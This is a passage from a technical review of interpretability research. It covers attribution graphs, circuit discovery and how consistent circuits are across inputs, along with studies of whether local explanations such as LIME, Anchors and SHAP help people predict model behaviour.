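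Other researchers have tried to simplify attention itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced both the attention layers and the MLPs of a two-layer model with sparse components and recovered the circuit for repeating earlier text, but the model was too limited to show much else. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) broke the attention score into a few interpretable components.

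*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the model to use sparser attention. After retraining, ten graphs for GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to cover 90% of the influence. However, these simpler graphs explain the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

### Weights that hold on every prompt

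The features of a transcoder are the same on every prompt, and so are the weights that connect them directly through the residual stream. This gives circuit tracing a possible route from local graphs to a global account. If feature s comes before feature t, the weight between them is

V(s, t) = (sum of the outputs that s writes to the layers before t) · (the direction that t reads)

On a given prompt, the direct effect of s on t is V(s, t) times the activation of s.

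Most of these weights mean little. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has a non-zero weight, including pairs never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. Even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

They filter out interference by multiplying each weight by how active s tends to be when t is active:

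V(s, t) · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

A weight of 2 between features that never occur together becomes zero. A weight of 0.1 becomes 0.5 if s has an average activation of 5 when t is active. Many more of the top connections then make sense, but the result depends heavily on which features occur together and less on the weights. The formula also removes some real connections. If s always prevents t from activating, the two never occur together, so a connection that may be essential is set to zero. The formula also leaves out all effects that pass through attention.

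The approach worked best on addition. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 problems of the form a + b, with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most connections between these features were easy to interpret.

For 36 + 59, one pathway computes the last digit of the sum and another computes its approximate size. In the first, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promotes sums ending in 5. In the second, other features promote sums of around 92. Together, the two pathways lead to 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, with the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

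The features for pairs of digits are necessary because of how a single feature works. Its input is a sum of one part from the first number, p(a), and one part from the second, q(b). For any such sum,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. This argument covers every addition problem, which no single attribution graph could do.

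Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers can test every possible input and plot when each feature is active. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features when they relied on ordinary text examples. Outside arithmetic, they had some success, such as finding which kinds of harm feed into features for harmful requests, but they found most global connections hard to understand. *Circuit Insights* (2025) similarly reports that describing features from their weights alone worked well for features tied to specific tokens but poorly for those that depend on context.

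Another obstacle is that features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none. Larger transcoders capture more of the model's computation, but their features were even more specialised. This makes it harder to tell whether the same mechanism recurs on another prompt, since different features may play the same part there.

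The usual solution is to group related features by hand. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the grouping by comparing which tokens activate each unit and which outputs it promotes. They tested this on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Automatic descriptions predicted what activated each group about as well as human ones (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and predicted its effect on the output better (0.81 against 0.65).

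### Using the model's own parts

ADAG also uses no transcoders, and its units are the neurons in the model's own MLPs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits built from MLP neurons are about as sparse as those built from learned features, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Using neurons removes the transcoder's reconstruction error, but ADAG still freezes the model's nonlinear terms at their values on one prompt, as Golden does, so each graph remains local.

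Bushnaq and colleagues instead try to build explanations that are designed to combine. They split a model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, and look for the few pieces needed for each input.

Accuracy on each input would not be enough. One could invent a separate piece for every training input that reproduces the model's output there, and mark it as needed only for that input. Together the pieces would match the model perfectly on the training inputs, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they amount to a giant lookup table, which anyone could build without looking inside the model.

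They therefore require that switching on unneeded pieces, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. If S₁ contains the pieces needed for input x₁, and S₂ those needed for x₂, then the two sets together must still work for both:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

Ordinary local surrogates fail this test. For x₁·x₂, the tangent plane at (0.8, 0.5) is 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.4, and the one at (−0.8, −0.5) is −0.5x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4. Each gives the correct value of 0.4 at its own point, but their sum is −0.8 everywhere.

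On a language model with 67 million parameters, the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces even when Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number available eightfold, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. Replacing layers with the pieces raised the loss by a similar amount, 0.32 to 0.42, whether those layers received original activations or activations containing errors.

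But the pieces don't yet fully meet the requirement. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging combination of unneeded pieces, the gap between the outputs (measured by KL divergence) was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust local explanations must be to combine into a global one, and requiring complete robustness might rule out some good explanations. The attribution graphs they build from these pieces are also incomplete, because they record how strongly one piece influenced another on a prompt but can't be used to compute the model's output without running the model.

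## Whether mechanisms found on one input recur on others

When two attribution graphs differ, the model may have worked differently on the two prompts, or the transcoders may have misrepresented it. Researchers can avoid relying on transcoders by studying circuits, which are subsets of the model's own parts (attention heads, MLPs or single neurons) and the connections between them. If circuits for single inputs also can't be combined into an account of the model, poor surrogates can't be the only reason for the gap between local and global understanding.

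### Finding a circuit for one input

Researchers start with a pair of prompts with different answers. A standard task is indirect object identification (IOI), where the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A corrupted version of this prompt might replace the second "John" with a third name.

To measure how much one part matters, researchers run the model on the original prompt, replace that part's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt, and record how much the right answer's score falls. Doing this for every connection is slow. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports that such a method took about five hours for one prompt on GPT-2 Large.

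Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, within seconds. Let L be the score of the right answer and a_c the activation of part c, with x the original prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Then

score of c = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L/∂a_c

The derivative is the rate at which L changes with the activation, so the score is a linear approximation and fails where L levels off. Suppose L rises one for one with the activation up to 1 and is flat beyond that. If the activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, replacing the original value with the corrupted one lowers L by 1, but the score is zero because the derivative at 2 is zero.

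EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the derivative over points between the two prompts. Here the average is 0.5, so the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. RelP (relevance patching) computes the derivative with the attention weights and normalisation frozen, much as Golden does.

The highest-scoring parts, such as the top 10%, form the circuit for that input. They all belong to the model, but a local approximation still determines which ones are included.

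To build a task circuit from many inputs, most methods average each part's score over the inputs and keep the parts with the highest averages. A consensus circuit instead keeps the parts that appear in at least a given share of the per-input circuits. The two circuits can have no parts in common. Suppose connection A scores 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, B does the reverse, and C scores 0.4 on all of them. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so an averaged circuit of two connections contains A and B, although no input uses both. Each input's own two-connection circuit contains C and either A or B. A and B each appear in only half of these circuits, so a consensus threshold of 75% keeps only C.

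### Whole components recur, but neurons mostly don't

A task circuit should be consistent, meaning the same parts recur from input to input, and specific, meaning other tasks use different parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties on five open models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each task, they extracted circuits from 1,000 examples, once using whole components (attention heads and MLPs) as the parts and once using single MLP neurons.

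Let C_i be the circuit for input i, containing the top 10% of parts, and let S contain the parts that occur in at least half of these circuits. Then

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani removed S from the model and recorded the drop in accuracy. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit.

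| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Much of the reuse comes from MLPs, which are few and large and do work that most tasks need. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that addition didn't share with the task they compared it to, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

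Neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent across inputs. In a model with 229,376 neurons, a per-input circuit contains about 22,900, and at 3.9% reuse only about 900 of these belong to the recurring set. But removing the recurring set lowered the models' accuracy by about half, beyond the effect of removing the same number of random neurons. The low reuse therefore doesn't mean that each input has its own mechanism.

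Circuits of learned sparse features don't solve the problem either. In Gemma 2 2B, they were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Changing the attribution method also altered a circuit more than changing the task did. The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23. If the two circuits were the same size, they would share about 37% of their components. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

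The two methods may not be equally good, though. Removing EAP-IG's component circuits reduced the models' accuracy by 56% of its original value beyond the effect of a random removal, while removing RelP's reduced it by only 11%. Li and Subramani add that larger models might have the capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### One circuit from two mechanisms

A circuit that reproduces a model's answers on a whole dataset may not describe just one mechanism. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) demonstrates this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to say what box D contains.

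A circuit here is the 5% of connections in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that EAP-IG scored highest. Its fidelity is the share of the model's performance that it recovers when all other connections carry activations from a corrupted prompt.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Fidelity on addition | Fidelity on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
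| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each separate task doesn't work on the other task's examples, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. The mixture circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Averaging had the same effect here as in the example of connections A and B.

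A dataset for a single task may contain a mixture like that of addition and boxes, but one that is harder to notice. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the kind of names. They tested the circuit found on each variant on other variants of the same task, much as transfer error measures how far off a surrogate is at another input. They counted a circuit as failing if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than chance could explain.

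Researchers tested 136 pairs of task variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for variants of one task. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two didn't work for three. This might only mean that longer sums need extra steps.

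The totals also depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Some failures on that task were severe. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a fidelity of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

### Sorting inputs before averaging

If averaging mixes mechanisms, one remedy is to separate the inputs into groups first. For each input, Rai and colleagues find the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total attribution. They compress this set into 20 numbers, use a standard clustering algorithm to group inputs with similar numbers, and extract one circuit per group.

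Without task labels, the algorithm split mixtures of different tasks into groups that each contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2 Small, it formed four groups of IOI prompts and three of repeated sequences. The circuits from each group worked on that group's task but recovered almost nothing on the other.

Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the groups still separated the variants well, with all of the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples falling into groups where one variant dominated, compared with 50% under random assignment. But the circuits clearly specialised in different variants for only four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a boundary for two. On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. In these tests, the researchers also told the algorithm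 how many groups to form, which made its task easier.

Clustering therefore detects large differences between inputs but often misses subtle ones. It also does not provide a rule for choosing which circuit applies to a new input, and a set of local surrogates needs the same kind of rule.

### Circuits for a single question

Wu and Barez instead look for a separate circuit for each question. They tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. If L is the lead of the right option over the others, their fidelity score is

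1 − min( |L(model) − L(circuit)| / |L(model) − L(model on the corrupted question)|, 1 )

Suppose the model's lead is 4 on the original question and 1 on the corrupted one. Circuits with leads of 2.2 and 5.8 both differ from the model's original lead by 1.8, so both score 1 − 1.8/3 = 0.4.

When EAP-IG was applied to each question alone, the circuits needed about 200,000 of the model's 386,713 connections (51.7%) to reach an average fidelity of 0.6. Wu and Barez therefore asked another language model for nine paraphrases of each question, extracted a circuit from each of the ten versions, tested all ten circuits on the original question, and kept the best. The resulting circuits reached the same average with 5,000 connections (1.3%).

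Choosing the best of ten on the same question used to score them inflates the result. But selection alone doesn't explain it, because the best of ten random circuits scored only about 0.2 at that size. A small circuit can largely reproduce the answer to one question, but this doesn't show whether it would do so for another.

Wu and Barez measured how much the circuits overlap on IOI in GPT-2 Small, using other IOI prompts as the paraphrases. The average overlap was about 0.3, both among the circuits from a prompt and its paraphrases and between these circuits and the task circuit. Between 30% and 50% of the connections in a prompt's circuit also appeared in the task circuit. For one randomly chosen prompt, they compared the task circuit with six circuits from the prompt and its paraphrases, each with 500 connections, and found 66 connections common to all seven. Random circuits of that size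 would almost certainly share none.

A circuit found on a paraphrase often worked better on the original question than the question's own circuit did. This is easier to explain if the wordings share a mechanism and the scores from any one wording are noisy than if each wording triggers a different mechanism.

The ten circuits also differ in usefulness. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 Small strongly preferred the stereotypical pronoun, Wu and Barez switched off gender-related features they had located through the circuits. Using the best circuit for each prompt reduced the preference by an average of 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst.

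### Noise, redundancy or different mechanisms

Circuits found on two inputs can differ because the scores are noisy, because the model can compute the same answer in several ways, or because it processes the two inputs differently.

Noise contributes to the differences between circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that importance scores vary from input to input even when researchers measure each effect exactly, and that cut-offs turn small fluctuations into different circuits. If two connections score 0.50 and 0.49 and the circuit has room for only one, a slightly different sample can change which one is included.

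Better estimates can reduce this instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) used a less noisy variant of EAP-IG and found that circuits from resampled data overlapped at least as much as with the original method, at similar fidelity. Different sentence templates still produced distinct circuits, so noise doesn't explain all of the instability.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps only the components that are selected reliably over many random trials and leaves borderline ones undecided. On images, circuits from different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.973. The selection rule guarantees much of this stability, so the result mainly shows how much instability a fixed cut-off can add.

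Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue for redundancy in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that could perform IOI with every other connection set to zero, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from an earlier one. Two of the circuits scored the right name above the wrong one every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. Even without the penalty, twenty circuits from different random starts had only 20 connections in common.

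Suppose 20 connections each add 0.1 to the right answer's lead, and the model answers correctly whenever the lead exceeds 0.5. Any six connections are then enough, so there are 38,760 possible six-connection circuits, and many pairs of them have no connections in common. Chen and colleagues prove that faithful circuits with little overlap exist under fairly mild assumptions, including that contributions add up in roughly this way.

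But a circuit that can do the task alone may not be one that the full model relies on. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first of the two circuits, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit remained. Either the second circuit can't work without the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

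A stricter test also makes the circuits more alike. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just favor the right name. The lowest overlap between any two runs rose from 0.064 to 0.34. Some of the variety therefore comes from using too weak a test, just as many different surrogates can satisfy pointwise agreement.

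The full model also shows some evidence of redundancy. Removing any one of three important connections left GPT-2's accuracy on IOI at 99.8% or more, but removing any two of them reduced it to about 31%.

A transfer test is more informative than overlap for finding out whether inputs use different mechanisms. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, so a researcher could hardly have told the two kinds of pair apart from overlap alone.

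High overlap can also mislead, because the same components may carry different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) grouped IOI prompts in four languages by the components the model used on them and by the signals those components carried. The prompts clustered first by sentence template, regardless of language, and then by language within each template. The model evidently reuses components across languages, but some of their signals are specific to one language.

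### What recurs beneath the differences

Recurrence is easier to find by comparing what components do than by comparing lists of their connections. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that state a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that only give examples of it. Some attention heads took part in both cases and produced the same outputs, while unrelated tasks often used other heads. A few heads can therefore be both consistent across prompts and specific to a task, even though whole component circuits are not.

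Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that concepts also have a core shared across prompts. Their attribution graphs trace how a model comes to represent a concept such as toxicity, which they measure with a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations). The graphs varied between prompts outside this core, but across 100 prompts, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

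A random feature is a weak baseline, because only a few features are active on any prompt. A feature can also recur without representing the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it responded almost equally to positive and negative texts, so it probably detects the type of text. The core of recurring features was less pronounced for reasoning, where the relevant features varied more from prompt to prompt.

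Different features can play the same role on different inputs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used prompts asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city. They had a language model group each graph's features by their descriptions, and for 97 of 100 prompts it produced a group for the intermediate step, the state. This supports the claim that the model being studied usually works out the state as a step towards finding the capital, but it doesn't show that "Texas" and "Ohio" features connect to the rest of the network in the same way.

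Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested such roles by intervention. They grouped the features in a graph by their responses to several related prompts, then suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another. In 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, Gemma 2 2B switched to the other state's capital, compared with 0.7% for random features. For both the groups and the random features, they counted the best result from several combinations and strengths for each pair. Success rates on other topics ranged from 18.9% for questions about painters to 77.8% for books.

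Another way to look for mechanisms that recur is to pool results over different phrasings of a prompt. *Circuit-Diff*, software by Friedman and Song (2026), changes one fact in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower is located, and looks for features whose role changes. It can also pool each feature's score over rephrasings of the fact and discard features that behave inconsistently, though Friedman and Song have not evaluated this option.

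Their case studies show why tests of recurrence should include unrelated inputs. Across 25 edits, one feature recurred only in edits to facts about France, as expected if it represents France. Another recurred in 12 edits to unrelated facts, probably as a trace of the editing method. Averaging across inputs can discard too much. When Wu and Barez averaged scores over a question and its paraphrases, the resulting circuits were no better than those from the question alone, possibly because averaging gave less weight to connections that mattered only for the original wording.

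## What people conclude about a model from explained cases

A reader has to draw conclusions from an explanation, whether it consists of feature weights, rules or a circuit. Researchers can test those conclusions by asking the reader to predict the model's output on new inputs. A model is simulatable to the extent that people can make these predictions correctly.

Understanding a model also includes knowing when you can't predict its output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argue in *Anchors* that people hardly understand a model if they often think they know what it will do but are wrong. They therefore let readers answer "I don't know" and measure both precision, the share of a reader's predictions that are right, and perceived coverage, the share of inputs for which the reader makes a prediction.

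Suppose a reader sees the surrogate for x₁·x₂ at (0.8, 0.5), where raising x₁ increases the output, and then has to predict the effect of raising x₁ at random inputs. A reader who always answers "the output increases" has 100% coverage and 50% precision. One who gives that answer only when x₂ is positive has 50% coverage and 100% precision, but the surrogate doesn't include this condition, which the reader needs in order to generalize. A reader who applies the explanation everywhere anyway makes a separate mistake.

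### Explanations with and without a stated scope

Anchors, unlike LIME's surrogates, specify which inputs they apply to. For a model that judges the tone of film reviews, one anchor is that the model rates any sentence containing "not" and "bad" as positive. LIME's explanation of one such sentence gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader could wrongly assume that "not" is also positive in "not good".

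Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two methods with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted the outputs of models that estimated people's income, forecast whether police would arrest released prisoners again, and answered questions about two pictures. They made predictions before seeing any explanation and again after seeing one, and were told to answer only if very confident. Multiplying precision by coverage gives approximate shares of right and wrong predictions among all questions:

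| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 44% right, 36% wrong | 61% right, 28% wrong | 43% right, 0% wrong |
| Rearrest | 53% right, 11% wrong | 54% right, 1% wrong | 24% right, 1% wrong |
| First picture | 24% right, 15% wrong | 41% right, 30% wrong | 30% right, 2% wrong |
| Second picture | 21% right, 10% wrong | 41% right, 13% wrong | 27% right, 0% wrong |

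Anchors nearly eliminated wrong predictions, but the students made more correct predictions with LIME on every task. They extended explanations too far most clearly on the first picture, where LIME raised the share of questions they answered from 40% to 72% while their precision fell from 62% to 58%.

A second explanation didn't always help. Precision with LIME rose from 68% to 90% on income but fell from 98% to 73% on rearrest.

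A further test used a computer program instead of human readers, which removes human mistakes in arithmetic. When the program applied each LIME surrogate to every new case, 66% to 81% of its predictions were correct, depending on the dataset and model. Ribeiro and colleagues then restricted its predictions to cases where the surrogate's output passed a threshold, which they tuned until the program's precision matched that of anchors. At that precision, LIME covered more cases than anchors on the income data and fewer on the loan data.

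LIME's weights were therefore about as useful as the rules to a reader who knew when to trust them. But no real reader could have known when, because the threshold for trusting them ranged from 67% to 91% and could only be found using the test answers.

### When readers have to answer every question

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that letting people skip questions favours narrow explanations. They also point out that people can often predict an accurate model's output by guessing the correct answer, without understanding the model. In their tests, participants had to answer every question, and in the test on new inputs, the model was wrong on half of the cases.

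Participants took two kinds of test. In forward simulation, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output on new inputs, then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted its output for an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Any improvement between the two rounds should come from the explanations, not from seeing more examples.

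Thirty-two trained undergraduates gave 2,166 responses about two neural networks, one for film reviews and one for census data on income. Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a method that shows a similar known example (prototype), one that edits the input until the prediction changes (decision boundary), and a combination of all four. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

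| Method | Reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Combination | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two results, LIME on census data and the prototype method in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant. Even these are weak evidence, because among 20 comparisons, about one would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. The study was also small, and the confidence interval for LIME on census data ran from about 2 to 20 points.

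Anchors did much worse here than in the earlier study, probably because its main benefit is that readers know when not to answer, and this test gave them no credit for abstaining.

One item shows that explanations can lack the information needed to predict a model's output on a changed input. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and participants had to predict its output after three words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so a careful reader could have recognised that it didn't cover the new sentence, but it gave no other basis for a prediction. LIME gave small weights to all the changed words, which suggested that the prediction would stay positive. The prediction became negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were right.

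Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's output better with explanations they rated highly, so readers' ratings of an explanation may not indicate whether it helps them.

### Overrating one's own understanding

People often believe they understand how a complex system such as a bicycle works until they try to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether local SHAP explanations give people the same illusion about a whole model.

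The model was a random forest that predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, with each cell coloured by its SHAP value. They could load other requests and try out invented ones. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant also knowing how individual values affect the prediction and interact.

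| Average rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting eight outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Supervised participants got an average of 2.85 of the eight predictions right and online participants got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The online group was less confident at the end than before seeing any explanation.

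The model used seven features, five with two possible values, one with three and one with four, so it had only 384 possible inputs. Participants still overrated their understanding of it. However, nobody took the prediction test without explanations, so we can't tell from the study whether the SHAP values helped.

The errors arose partly because the SHAP values in the table didn't show how features interact, and partly because some participants turned fragments of the explanations into general rules. For example, they remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but overlooked the effect of another feature, such as gender. Some also assumed that a feature's effect always ran in one direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

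Writing an explanation significantly lowered the supervised group's ratings but not those of the online group, who spent less time on it. Taking the test changed neither group's ratings much until they saw their results. Asking readers to test themselves can therefore correct overconfidence if they see their results. Chromik and colleagues didn't give a second test, so it is unclear whether participants' predictions would also have improved.

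Readers can draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, even when it is completely accurate. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people to judge statements about four types of explanation, some about information the explanation provided and others about information it didn't. For instance, a counterfactual explanation names changes that would alter a decision, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the features it names are the most important.

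The explained models were a logistic regression and a decision tree, both simple enough to explain faithfully, so inaccurate surrogates can't account for the errors. People understood feature importance scores and plots of the model's decisions better than the other two types, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from them. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanations' limits. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations to fill the gaps.

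### When readers can see the whole model

If people misjudge a model only because they lack information about it, showing them the whole model should fix that. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its full formula or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments.

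In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula predicted it worst, worse even than those who saw no formula. The eight-feature formula was complete and held for every apartment, so people had trouble using it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the amount of detail overwhelmed them.

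Seeing the formula also made it harder to notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth of the original, gave the same result. People who can predict a model's output may therefore still fail to recognise when it is wrong.

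Two simple changes seemed to help. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants, chosen at random, saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, and among them the formula no longer had a significant effect. The evidence for the warning is stronger, because the benefit of estimating first rests on a comparison between separate experiments.

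### Language models as readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another and measures

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

In that set-up, the reader also receives an explanation of each new input. The score therefore doesn't measure how much a reader can learn about unexplained cases from explained ones.

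Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They showed four language models examples of a text classifier's predictions, some with explanations such as LIME's word weights, and then had them predict the classifier's output on new texts without explanations. Three of the four predicted slightly better when the examples had included explanations, while Llama 3.1 8B did not.

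The readers may have hardly needed the explanations. Given only the task and the class names, they predicted the classifier's output with over 70% accuracy on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. To reach 70%, a reader had to give the classifier's wrong label on at least 40% of the cases it misclassified. Readers could evidently do this from general knowledge of the task.

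Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" was meant to prevent this. But when Poché and colleagues supplied explanations that only revealed which real class each label stood for, they beat every genuine method of the same kind. A high score can therefore mean that an explanation revealed what the labels stood for, rather than how the classifier works.

The clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where general knowledge helped less. The readers were models with at most 15 billion parameters that did not reason before answering. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve the task better without them.

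Other recent studies use explanations that a language model writes about its own answers, not fitted surrogates. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging these explanations by a similar standard, which is whether they help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied this test to people and language models. Twenty-eight people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related one. With an explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. As with SHAP, people felt they had learned much more than their predictions showed.

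Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. Across the explained models and types of question, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for the weaker language model reading the explanations and by about 15 for the stronger one. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An improvement in a language model's predictions is therefore poor evidence that people would improve too.

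The participants' comments show both kinds of failure. One person couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737, because the follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation didn't address. Another took a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs as a sign of how GPT-4 would judge police officers. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the new question.

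## Which general claims local faithfulness can support

In the reader studies, people turned a few explanations into general rules and trusted those rules too much. Some general claims follow from local evidence, but some need far more of it than others.

### From explained inputs to the whole model

Anyone who hopes to understand a model by explaining its outputs one at a time relies on an inference like this:

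1. Each surrogate in a sample is faithful in a region around its input.
2. The sample is representative of the inputs the model will receive.
3. Together, the regions cover the inputs of interest.
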